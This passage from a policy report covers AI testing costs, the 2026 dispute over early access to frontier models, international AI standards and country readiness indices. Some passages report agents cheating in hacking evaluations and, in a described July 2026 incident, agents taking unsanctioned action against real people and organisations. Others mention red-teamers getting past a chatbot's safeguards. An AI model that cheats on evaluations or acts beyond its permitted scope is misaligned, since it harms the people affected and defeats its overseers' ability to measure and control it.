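Those savings apply to a fixed level of ability. An institute that tests the newest models has to pay their prices and let them work for longer. For its February 2026 estimates of hacking ability, the British institute gave each model up to 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute allowed up to 100 million tokens when it tested Anthropic's model that spring, and that performance was still improving at the limit. About 120 runs at that limit would use as many tokens as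 the whole of HELM.

Testing needs such large budgets because AI agents work by trial and error. A tester who stops an agent early may conclude that it can't do a job it would have finished later. The AI Security Institute found that tests with a fixed budget can understate ability across several kinds of task. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, according to The Decoder, and the longer a task takes a human expert, the more tokens an agent needs. Frontier testing may therefore keep getting more expensive as models take on longer jobs, even while each token gets cheaper. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) quotes the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

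Some tests don't need a large computing budget. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, all the models reached their best scores within the standard budget. According to the institute, extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running the code it has written. A health ministry checking whether the medicines chatbot gives the right dose therefore needs to spend far less on computing than an institute testing whether a model can hack into a bank.

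The ministry's main expense would be staff, because adapting tests takes manual work that cheaper tokens do little to reduce. Dias describes how evaluators adapted an English-language test of social bias for India. They checked the question templates by hand, changing or adding some where necessary, and annotators judged whether the questions made sense in India. The team then machine-translated the questions into seven Indian languages, had human translators check the results, and devised new ways of scoring, all before running the first experiment.

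Privacy law can make AI safety assessments more expensive. AICE Africa, a research organisation in Kenya, assesses AI safety with techniques that keep personal data on local devices, because the region's laws restrict moving it across borders. Dias calls these techniques extremely difficult and costly, and says anonymising the data could protect people equally well for a fraction of the price.

Frontier tests also need skilled staff to check how a model got its score and to watch it while it works. The AI Security Institute found that models cheated in all of its evaluations of hacking ability. On 28 July 2026 the institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute's *Incident Report* explains that agents it was testing, with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off, had taken unsanctioned action against real people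 and organisations. The institute is one of the best-funded testers in the world and still lost control of an experiment, so a new institute with a handful of staff should probably not begin with this kind of test.

### Where the computing power is

Using data from mid-2025, Dias estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the world's GPU clusters and China has 15 per cent, which leaves 10 per cent for all other countries combined. Only 33 countries have data centres that can train or run AI models. India and South Africa are among them, but most developing countries are not.

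Testers who lack chips in their own country can rent them over the internet. In December 2025 Google Cloud charged from about $500 a month for its least powerful GPUs to $64,000 for its most powerful. India's $2 million would pay for about two and a half of the most expensive rentals for a year, with nothing left for staff. The British institute has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Renting is hardest for universities and civil society groups, which in many countries do much of the testing that governments don't. Renting also requires a good internet connection, and only 38 per cent of Africans had stable internet access in 2024.

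A shortage of local chips is less of an obstacle to testing closed models, because the models run on the developer's computers and the tester needs only an account. However, the companies that make the leading closed models are mostly American, and the US government can influence who gets an account, as it did several times in 2026.

### The dispute over early access in 2026

Once a developer puts a model on sale, an institute can test it as any other customer could. Access before release gives testers time to report a fault before criminals can exploit it.

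In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that it kept from the public because it feared the model would find and exploit weaknesses in computer networks around the world. According to The Indian Express, the British institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, and released its findings six days after the announcement. In one simulation, an attacker needs 32 steps to break into a company's network, which would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Mythos performed best, and the next best model averaged 16 steps. Mythos failed to complete another simulation, which involved industrial equipment, and the institute cautioned that the simulated networks had no active defenders. Security experts cited the findings widely because hardly anyone else outside Anthropic could examine the model.

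In June the American government temporarily barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's later models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It acted after officials found a way around the models' safeguards, and Anthropic withdrew both worldwide for several weeks, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times story. In August the Financial Times reported that Britain's Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the effects of losing access to the newest models.

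Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September and gave it only to approved American organisations. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that the British institute did not get access. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic said it was working with the American government to widen access at home and abroad as quickly as possible. Some British officials suspected that the American government had asked for the restriction, but had no confirmation. The Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release.

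On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) and *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) attribute the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

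The American government's reason was that it wanted to make sure its own systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior official told Politico that the companies were American and that the White House had applied this policy to every new frontier model. Britain had tested GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, which is consistent with the official's account only if American testers had already examined Astra. The policy delays Britain's tests rather than ending them, but a delay of a few weeks can use up all the time between a model's completion and its release.

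The British government avoided a public quarrel. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged in a letter that it had no access to Mythos 5.1, and wrote that Anthropic had made clear that nor did any other organisation outside the United States. The government said in a statement carried by Business Standard that the institute was still working closely with Washington, Anthropic and OpenAI, and that no country could deal with these risks alone. The timing was awkward for the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had spent that week at the United Nations proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI safety worldwide. President Trump dismissed global regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

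On 12 October the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models. This followed work with developers and the American government, according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The only model Narayan named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Since the reported request concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, the announcement does not show that the institute had received Mythos 5.1 or the models launched on 22 September. Ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Narayan was confident about the latest models, but The Indian Express reported him as adding that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

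### What access other governments obtained

In April, American testers and the British institute had early access to Mythos, but the institutes in Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and elsewhere did not. In September, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States, including the British institute, had early access to Mythos 5.1.

The EU tried to obtain frontier models for cyber security tests, but in June 2026 The Decoder found no official confirmation of an agreement with Anthropic or OpenAI. Bloomberg had reported that ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, would receive Mythos, but this remained unconfirmed because the agency could not comment, even after several days of requests. After the June export controls, the European Commission called safety a shared problem and warned that such measures should not discriminate against partners.

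The EU's AI Office has legal powers that the British institute lacks, but the AI Act covers models that a company puts on the European market. When a developer offers a model only to selected American organisations, European officials have much less legal basis to act, even if criminals could later use a similar model to attack European hospitals.

The American centre got earlier access than anyone else. According to Transformer, it seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before the June ban, and its findings had little influence on the decision, which the president's advisers and business leaders fought over. In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. ABC News later reported that officials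 had asked the centre's leaders to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared this would politicise the centre's findings, while supporters thought it might bring the centre more attention and money.

Whether testers publish their results matters to countries that have no testers of their own. When the British institute examined Mythos in April, governments such as those of Kenya and Paraguay could read the results within a week. If American officials test first and publish nothing, other governments won't learn what the model can do or whether anyone has fixed its faults.

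### Why money does not guarantee access

The British institute's agreements with the main developers are voluntary, and the companies don't tell its researchers how they train and build their leading models. A bigger budget pays for more testers and computing power but doesn't change either fact.

Money helps an institute get access to models indirectly, by making it useful to developers. In the spring of 2026 the British red team needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking advice. It passes such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults and report back. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list multiple vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. A company that gets this help for free has a good reason to keep sharing its models, and an institute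 with ten staff can offer less of it.

The limits of that bargain became clear in September, when a request from the developers' own government outweighed the British institute's usefulness to them, even though the institute was as skilled as it had been in April. This is the main weakness in the argument that other countries could secure early access by copying the British model. They would need British levels of funding to be worth a developer's time, and the US government could still delay their access.

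Dependence could also make a tester less frank, since a company might withhold its next model from an institute that embarrassed it. There is no clear sign of this in Britain. Anthropic left the institute out of the Mythos 5.1 tests only weeks after the institute disclosed the July incident, which involved Mythos 5, but Anthropic gave no public reason, so any link would be a guess. But because the institute keeps much of its research private, outsiders can't judge whether it holds anything back for the companies' sake.

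The British government is also relying more on the same developers in other work. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, is to receive £100 million from the Treasury and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits are prepaid use of a company's models, so the lab can use them only while the company and its government allow it.

A law requiring access to models would strengthen testers' position, but mainly in large markets, because a company that earns little in a country can refuse to offer its model there. Foreign governments may also retaliate. Dias points out that the EU's rules for AI companies drew tariff threats, and expects developing countries to find such pressure harder to resist, especially if they depend on foreign aid.

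### What open-weight models change

Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission. Testers can download it, run it privately and alter it, and the only running cost is computing power, as the AI Security Institute explains. The developer can't secretly change the model they are testing or withdraw their access. Testers can also remove its safeguards themselves, which usually requires the developer's help with a closed model.

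A government without ties to Silicon Valley companies can test open-weight models without negotiating for access. It still has to pay for chips and staff, but it knows what they cost. The testing methods are largely the same as for closed models, according to Dias, so staff who learn on open-weight models could later test closed ones. A poorer country could also share the work, since testers in several countries can examine exactly the same model and check one another's results.

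Open-weight models also give some idea of what closed ones can do. The British institute estimated that the best of them were four to seven months behind leading closed models in hacking ability. If so, a country that could not examine Mythos in April 2026 could start studying a similarly capable open-weight model sometime between August and November. That would help it prepare its defences, but would come too late to warn it of what Mythos users could already do.

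The drawback is that testing after release can't prevent the release. If testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the developer can add a safeguard for every user at once. But nobody can recall an open-weight model from people who have already downloaded it, and those people can remove its safeguards or retrain it on harmful material. Dias therefore recommends closer attention to how organisations document downloads, check their customers and manage training data.

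Testers can't learn much about one product by examining another. If a medicines chatbot in Asunción runs on a closed American model, testing an open-weight model's answers in Guaraní won't show whether the chatbot's answers are right. The Paraguayan health ministry could check the chatbot's answers through an ordinary paid account, without early access or a large computing budget. It would need people who know both medicine and Guaraní, and would have to repeat the check whenever the developer changed the model.

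## Who writes AI standards and who can certify against them

Joining the committee that writes international AI standards is much easier than testing a frontier model, which takes money and the developer's permission. Any country whose standards body is a full member of ISO can join without approval from AI developers or the US government. The committee is therefore far larger than the International Network, and its members include some of the poorest countries in Africa. But members have little influence unless they can also spare experts to do the drafting, and few poorer countries hold the posts that shape the text.

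### How SC 42 makes a standard

The committee's full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. It belongs to ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes standards for electrical and electronic technology. It first met in 2018. By July 2026 it had published 44 standards and was developing another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a fact sheet from the Luxembourg government. Its members are national standards bodies, each with one vote. Companies, universities and consumer groups mostly take part through their national body.

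A standard normally goes through six steps:

1. A national body or partner organisation proposes a project and suggests an editor. Participating members vote on it, usually over twelve weeks. Two-thirds of those voting must approve, and at least five countries must promise to supply experts.
2. The experts write a working draft. A convenor chairs their group, while the editor looks after the text and proposes a response to each comment.
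3. SC 42 circulates a committee draft, and its members comment until they reach consensus.
4. ISO and IEC send a draft standard to all their full members, including countries outside SC 42. At least 75 per cent of the votes cast must be in favour.
5. The members vote again on a final draft, with the same threshold.
6. ISO and IEC publish the standard, which national bodies can then adopt, translate and sell.

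The ISO/IEC Directives, the two organisations' shared rulebook, set the rules for the first step, and ISO (2026) describes the later votes. A participating member must vote on every formal ballot and contribute to meetings. An observer receives the documents and may comment and attend meetings, but cannot vote in the committee. Observers and full ISO members with no seat in SC 42 can vote at the fourth step, but by then they can do little more than accept or reject a text that others have spent years writing.

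ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 tries to settle disagreements before it votes. Its *Resolutions taken during the 14th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) treats every resolution as unanimous unless the text notes otherwise. A country that wants a clause changed therefore needs somebody in the working group while the clause is still a draft.

India has shown that a developing country can take a standard from proposal to publication. In 2018 it proposed a standard on managing the analysis of very large datasets. SC 42 approved the project in October 2019, with Gautam Banerjee of India as editor, and published it as ISO/IEC 24668 in 2022 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2024). India had to keep an expert on one document for several years, which is normal. For a standard on how organisations govern their use of AI, the committee planned 19 months just to get from committee draft to publication, and missed its target date.

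### Who has a seat

ISO listed 31 participating and 16 observing members of SC 42 in December 2020. By September 2025 there were 49 and 26, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025). The plan classes about a third of the members as developing countries but doesn't define the term.

A slightly older membership list includes 41 participating countries. The table sorts them by region and by the World Bank's 2025 income groups, with Turkey under the Middle East and Russia under Europe. It excludes observers and countries that have joined since.

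| Region | Participating members | Low- or middle-income countries among them |
|---|---|---|
| Europe | 20 | None |
| Africa | 5 | DR Congo, Egypt, Rwanda, Uganda, Zimbabwe |
| East Asia | 3 | China |
| Southeast Asia | 3 | Malaysia, Philippines |
| Middle East | 3 | Turkey |
| Central Asia and the Caucasus | 2 | Azerbaijan, Kazakhstan |
| North America | 2 | None |
| South Asia | 1 | India |
| Latin America | 1 | Ecuador |
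| Oceania | 1 | None |
| Total | 41 | 13 |

Thirteen of 41 is 32 per cent, close to the committee's own figure. Low- and middle-income countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so they are still badly under-represented, and Europe alone has almost half the votes. But the committee is much more open than the International Network. The two memberships also overlap less than one might expect. Rwanda and Uganda vote on AI standards but are not in the Network, while Kenya, a Network member, was not among the 41, and nor was Brazil.

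Many members don't come to meetings. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), Enterprise Singapore expected just over 35 national bodies at SC 42's April 2026 meeting, about half of those with a seat. The parent committee, JTC 1, met in São Paulo the following month, and its record of the meeting lists Peru as the only observer country present (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2026).

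### Who holds the pen

SC 42 and the committees it works with fill 15 convenor posts in its working groups. The 2025 business plan lists each convenor's country. Ireland has the most, with three. Britain, Japan and the United States have two each, and Australia, China, France, Italy, South Africa and Switzerland have one each. High-income countries hold 13 of the 15 posts. No convenor comes from Latin America, South Asia or Southeast Asia. The South African convenor, Avashlin Moodley, co-leads the group on language technology on behalf of ISO's committee on language and terminology.

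The United States also runs the secretariat of SC 42. Wael William Diab, an American, has chaired the committee from the start, and his current term runs to the end of 2027, according to ISO.

In October 2020 the committee reappointed editors for 11 projects. Four went to British editors, two each to French and German editors, and one each to editors from China, India and Japan. Five years later the convenor posts were spread across more countries, but not many more poor ones.

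China's single convenor post is surprising given its standing in ISO and IEC as a whole. The United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024) found that China had become the most active participant across the two organisations, and that its leadership posts in their technical committees had increased at least fivefold. Its rise shows that a country outside the rich world can gain influence if its government pays for decades of attendance, which few other developing countries could afford.

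They do better in ISO's general management. Members elected Brazil, Colombia and Uganda to the ISO Council for 2026 to 2028, according to ISO (2025). Caroline Outa of Kenya chairs CASCO, the ISO committee on how to check whether products and organisations meet standards, as The Star's *Kenya champions global trade standards at ISO assembly in Kigali* (2025) reported. Her post is somewhat relevant to AI because CASCO and SC 42 share a working group on certification schemes for AI systems. The group's two convenors come from Switzerland and Australia.

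Outside organisations can also influence drafts through liaison status, which lets them comment and send experts but not vote. ISO's page for SC 42 lists 29 such organisations, not counting ISO and IEC committees. At least ten represent European institutions, industries, workers or civil society, including the European Commission and the European Parliament. The list includes no regional bodies from Africa, Asia or Latin America, such as the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). This may be the cheapest gap to close, because a single African Union liaison could follow drafts for dozens of governments that can't each afford a delegation.

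The main expense of taking part is probably specialists' time. ISO assigns each member a number of units and charges 4,825 Swiss francs per unit in 2026. That fee gives a national body access to all of ISO's work, but for AI it also needs specialists who can read long drafts, attend calls and travel. About half of those at SC 42's meetings now attend online, which saves on flights but not on working time. Luxembourg, with fewer than 700,000 people, has 28 national delegates following AI standards, according to Portail Qualité. A small country can evidently take part if it has enough specialists and their employers let them spend time on it.

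### The ITU and the European committee

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also writes AI standards, particularly for communications networks and multimedia. Its 194 member states include nearly every country. Its standards, called Recommendations, are free to download, while national bodies usually sell ISO's. This makes the ITU easier than ISO for a poor country to join and learn from. But membership only gives a government the right to take part. Companies and universities can also join, and a company that sends six engineers has more effect on a technical text than a government that sends one diplomat.

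The European committee has fewer members but more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up their Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) in 2021. It has more than 300 experts from over 20 countries, according to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), and Denmark's standards body runs the secretariat, as CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. The committee writes the standards that support the EU's AI Act. Once the European Commission has formally listed such a standard, regulators presume that a product that follows it meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). Companies can prove compliance in other ways, but that is usually harder.

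A firm in Nairobi that sells recruitment software in Europe will therefore have a strong reason to follow rules that no Kenyan could vote on. Kenya can influence these rules indirectly through SC 42, because JTC 21 considers international standards for adoption and the two committees develop some projects together. But JTC 21 wrote its own standard on quality management for the AI Act, EN 18286:2026, so a company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't assume it also meets the European rules.

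Delay has also concentrated the European work among fewer people. Slides published by the Council of the EU give April 2025 as the original deadline for the standards and project delivery in the second half of 2026. In October 2025 the European bodies asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group to finish six of the most delayed texts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) specified that the group should consist of already active experts. That was a reasonable way to save time, but it fits poorly with the aim of the committee's special task group on inclusiveness, which is to bring in people who are not yet active. By July 2026 JTC 21 had published EN 18286, while its standards on risk management, bias and cybersecurity were still drafts.

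### From a standard to a certificate

ISO/IEC 42001 is the AI standard with the most developed certification system. SC 42 approved the project in 2020, and the standard came out in December 2023. A company that wants a certificate first buys the standard and sets up what it requires, such as an AI policy, named people in charge, risk assessments and internal checks. It then hires a certifier, whose auditors read the documents, interview staff and look for evidence that the company does what its documents describe. If they are satisfied, the certifier issues a certificate, normally for three years, and returns every year to check.

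The certifier may in turn ask an accreditation body to assess it. Since July 2025 both have had a standard for this, ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI requirements to ISO's general rules for certifiers of management systems. For instance, auditors must have specialised knowledge of AI. Certifiers had worked without these rules for a year and a half, which helps to explain why even Britain's accreditation body was still at the pilot stage in September 2025.

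Almost all the accreditation bodies behind ISO/IEC 42001, the certifiers they accredit and the organisations with certificates are in the Global North, according to Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026). India's accreditation body has only recently begun to adapt its framework. *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, their paper, reports minimal uptake in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and most of South and Southeast Asia. Galdon Clavell and Magaard work for Eticas, which audits AI systems, so they have a professional interest in showing that checks are scarce, but the late arrival of ISO/IEC 42006 makes their account plausible. Singapore is a partial exception, since Enterprise Singapore runs an accreditation programme for ISO/IEC 42001, according to VietnamPlus' *Singapore pioneers standardisation of generative AI testing*.

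### Getting certified in a country without a certifier

A software firm in Asunción can still get a certificate. It can hire a large international certification company, which may have an office in the region and whose auditors can work by video or fly in. The certifier's accreditation will come from a foreign body, such as the American or British one, but customers abroad may prefer that because they are more likely to recognize the name. Where mutual recognition covers this kind of certificate, accreditors in other countries will accept it.

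The firm will probably pay more than a similar one in Leeds. Certifiers usually quote each client a price based mostly on how many days the audit takes, which depends on the company's size and what it does with AI. At $1,000 a day, an audit that takes six days in the first year and two in each of the next two years would cost $10,000. Flights and hotels at $3,000 a year would raise the total to $19,000. Video audits would remove most of the difference, but the firm would still have to cover the cost of translating documents for a foreign auditor and the staff time needed to set up the management system. For a small firm, the cost of that staff time could easily exceed the fee.

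Relying on foreign certifiers also makes it harder to complain about careless ones. Complaints about a certifier go to the body that accredited it. A Paraguayan hospital that suspected its supplier's certificate was worthless would have to pursue the matter with an organisation abroad, in a foreign language, and its own government would have no authority over the outcome.

Even a careful certifier checks how a company manages its AI, not how the AI behaves, which is why Galdon Clavell and Magaard call ISO/IEC 42001 a low bar. More certifiers in Paraguay would make it cheaper for local firms to reach foreign customers, but would do much less for patients who use the medicines chatbot.

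Certificates for AI products could do more for patients in Asunción. The rules in ISO/IEC 42006 can form part of a wider scheme for certifying products, and SC 42 is developing a framework for such schemes, ISO/IEC 42007. Singapore has proposed a standard method for testing generative AI, ISO/IEC 42119-8, which includes work on benchmarks and red teaming. Patients in Asunción would still learn little from a product certificate unless its tests included questions in Guaraní.

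### The count of 118 countries

The best-known statistic on who takes part in AI governance covers declarations and principles rather than technical standards. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI examined seven non-UN initiatives, including the Bletchley summit declaration and the AI principles of the OECD, whose members are mostly rich countries. Seven countries had taken part in all of them, and 118, mostly in the Global South, had taken part in none.

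The first number is not very informative, because one of the initiatives was a statement by G7 ministers, so only the G7's seven member countries could have been in all seven. The 118 is more informative, since a country needed to join just one initiative to stay out of that group. SC 42's 75 members happen to leave about the same number of UN members without a seat. But any of those with full ISO membership could join SC 42, whereas no country can apply for a place in the G7.

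The UN has since created its own forum. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates to a new scientific panel on AI, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel will report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects on society. The United States objected to it, as Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported, although two members are American and two are Chinese. The panel would not change the 2024 figures, which covered only initiatives outside the UN, although it gives scientists from countries that had no part in those initiatives a chance to shape the evidence governments read. Its members serve in a personal capacity, however, and write assessments rather than rules.

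### Whether a country loses by staying away

Dias lists weak representation in international forums among the obstacles to AI assurance in developing countries. This matters partly because experts tend to leave out problems they have never met. According to Dias, the bias test that evaluators adapted for India originally left out caste. They could change it because it was only a research tool. A similar omission in an international standard would be harder to correct. Under World Trade Organization rules, governments must base their technical regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. The rules make allowances for developing countries, but to use these allowances, a government needs experts who can explain what is wrong with the standard.

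Most countries adopt most of their standards from elsewhere, including those for paper sizes and shipping containers, and are better off for it. SC 42 has more than 800 experts, and a country can benefit from their work without paying them. Much of what ISO/IEC 42001 requires, such as records and clear responsibilities, makes as much sense in Kampala as in Dublin. Dias counts this kind of organisational assurance among the "low-hanging fruit" for developing countries. If Paraguay's few AI specialists spent three years negotiating a management standard, they could not spend that time checking what chatbots tell Paraguayan patients.

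For management and vocabulary, the stronger case is for adopting standards that others have written. That case is much weaker for testing standards, because they determine what counts as evidence that a system works. The SC 42 group that South Africa co-leads is writing one of these, ISO/IEC 23282, on how to evaluate language technology. If the method is designed only for languages with a standard spelling and plenty of written text, a developer could follow it faithfully and learn almost nothing about how a chatbot handles a mixture of Spanish and Guaraní. A government with two specialists to spare can't follow 48 projects, but it could assign both to this one.

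## What country readiness assessments find

Readiness assessments try to grade countries by combining separate facts, such as whether a country has an AI safety institute, a testing budget or a seat on a standards committee. The grades make countries easy to compare, but they depend heavily on what the researchers asked and how much credit they gave for rules that nobody has yet applied.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) contains the assessment most directly relevant to advanced models. It examines how prepared 24 countries are for the risks of non-military frontier AI.

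### How documents become a grade

The researchers asked 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped the questions into 22 indicators, and the indicators into six dimensions, such as institutions and technical safety. They placed each country in one of five tiers on each indicator, from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. They counted laws and institutions that existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement, exercises and published reports that took place between January 2024 and that date.

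The indicator closest to model testing concerns red teaming, tests of whole systems and safety audits. It has four questions:

1. Have institutions in the country published red-team results for a specific model or system?
2. Do arrangements exist for assessing safety before a model's deployment or release?
3. Have institutions in the country published results from testing a whole system or an AI agent?
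4. Is there official guidance on red teaming or safety evaluation?

The researchers start at the top of the scale and give the first tier whose conditions the country meets.

| Tier | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| S | Yes to 1, 2 and 3 |
| A | Yes to 1 and 3, or yes to 2, 3 and 4 |
| B | Yes to 1, or yes to 2 and to either 3 or 4 |
| C | Yes to any one of 2, 3 and 4 |
| D | No to all four |

Suppose a country's law requires a safety assessment before release and its government has published a handbook on red teaming, but nobody there has published a test of any model. The researchers would answer yes to questions 2 and 4 and give the country a B. A second country with neither the law nor the handbook would also get a B, for question 1 alone, if a company there had published red-team results for its own model. If the company also published a test of an AI agent, the grade would rise to A, even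 if no public body in the country had tested anything. The researchers accept model cards, in which developers describe their own models, as sources.

An AI safety institute has a limited effect on a country's grades. Whether a country has an institute is just one of seven questions under the indicator on coordination and regulation, where an institute alone earns a C and a country can get an A without one. An institute can also help a country's grade for safety research, but that grade reaches A only if there are published reports and either funding or an official method for assessing risk.

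### What the 24 countries have in place

The researchers treat an S or an A as a sign of "relatively stable arrangements". About 39 per cent of the 528 grades, which cover 22 indicators in 24 countries, are an S or an A. The table shows this share for each dimension and the number of countries that reached S or A on its strongest and weakest indicators.

| Dimension | Grades of S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
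|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Government's own resources and internal rules (7) |
| Risk monitoring, warning and response | 44% | Spotting and tracking risks (16) | Registering and auditing AI systems (6) |
| Coordination and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises (7) |
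| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Incident reporting (6) |
| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Deployment controls (5) |
| Accountability and ecosystem governance | 27% | Responsibility for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

The researchers found that less than 40 per cent of countries reached S or A for red teaming, which means nine at most. Governments have evidently found it easier to adopt standards and attend meetings than to test models or collect incident reports.

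The grading rules exaggerate that contrast. A country can get an A for standards if it has a voting seat on SC 42, the international AI standards committee, has adopted international standards word for word, and has published a plan for more, even if nobody has to use them. A country can get an A for deployment controls only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since January 2024. A country with a strong law but no such case can get a B at most. The figure of five countries is therefore better evidence that few governments have used such controls than that few have them.

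An A for incident reporting is similarly hard to get because it requires an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, and a public record that the authorities received or handled a specific incident. But different thresholds can't explain the whole pattern, because an A for laws and policies also requires regulators to have acted on a specific AI product, and more than half of the countries achieved that.

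Written rules are enough for a high grade on independent verification. A country gets an A if its law requires outside assessment of certain AI systems before use and continued supervision afterwards. The country gets this grade even if no assessor has yet examined a system. Ten countries reached S or A on this indicator, but that count doesn't show how many have working assessors. EU regulations count in full for France, Germany and Italy, so one EU law can raise all three countries' grades at once.

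### Rich and poor countries in the sample

Thirteen of the 24 countries are high-income and eight are upper-middle-income. Only Egypt, Ethiopia and India represent the dozens of countries that the World Bank classes as lower-middle or low income.

The high-income group did best overall, with stronger laws, safety research, evaluation and specialist bodies. The upper-middle-income group, which includes Brazil, China and South Africa, made progress on institutions and risk monitoring but was weaker on accountability and international coordination. The three poorest countries did about as well overall as the upper-middle-income group, although they were further behind on technical safety and accountability.

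That similarity is weak evidence that income stops mattering below the top group. A dimension with four indicators yields only 12 grades for the three poorest countries, so moving one country up on one indicator can change the group's share by eight percentage points. The same change moves the high-income group's share by two points. One of the three poorest countries is also India, which has a large technology industry.

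The researchers chose countries partly because enough public information was available on them, which tends to exclude countries with the least to report. The sample includes all nine countries that have a staffed AI safety institute of their own but leaves out Kenya, the International Network's only African member. The figure of 16 out of 24 countries for standards would therefore be very misleading as an estimate for the world. An A requires a voting seat on SC 42, which 49 countries had in September 2025, so at most about a quarter of the world's countries could have earned an A then.

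The researchers warn against applying their results to countries outside the sample. They also decline to add up the grades or rank the countries. That is sensible, because a total would let a good record of public consultation make up for having no one who can test a model.

### Who produced the assessment

The World Internet Conference (2026) describes itself as an international organisation, founded in July 2022 and based in Beijing. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge and Zeng Yi led the report. China Daily (2025) identifies Zeng as dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. Everyone in the writing group works for a Chinese institution or for the conference. The wider list of contributors includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, and people from the British Standards Institution, Sri Lanka's cyber emergency team and Smart Africa, an alliance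 of African governments.

The assessment grades China, among other countries. It gives countries credit for publishing benchmarks, and the Beijing institute maintains a safety benchmark, so the writers' own work may have helped China's grade. The same programme had also taken a position on global AI governance a year earlier, when the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) called for a system centred on the United Nations and criticised technology export controls.

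The grades may still be right. The questions and tier rules are public, so a sceptic can check a grade against the laws and registers, which makes the index much easier to challenge than one with secret weights.

### What other instruments measure

Several of the same researchers produce the AGILE Index. Its latest edition, *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025), covers 40 countries and combines measures of AI development and AI governance, so a country can gain points for a strong AI industry as well as for its safeguards. Unlike the 24-country assessment, it gives overall scores. China came first with 70.1 points, and the United States scored 69.9.

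The Global Index on Responsible AI is based on human rights. *Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) presents the second edition, which covers 135 countries and draws on more than 68,000 pieces of data that local researchers collected. The 38 indicators include children's rights, labour protections, access to redress and the rule of law (Adeleke, Adams and colleagues, 2026, *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026*). A country loses points if there is credible evidence that its government uses AI systems that pose unacceptable risks.

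The average score was about 35 out of 100. Adams and colleagues also looked for evidence that governments were applying their policies. Where a policy on a given topic was in force, they found such evidence in 55 per cent of cases worldwide and 45 per cent in the Global South. Only 22 per cent of the cases in the Global South involved binding rules, compared with 58 per cent in the Global North.

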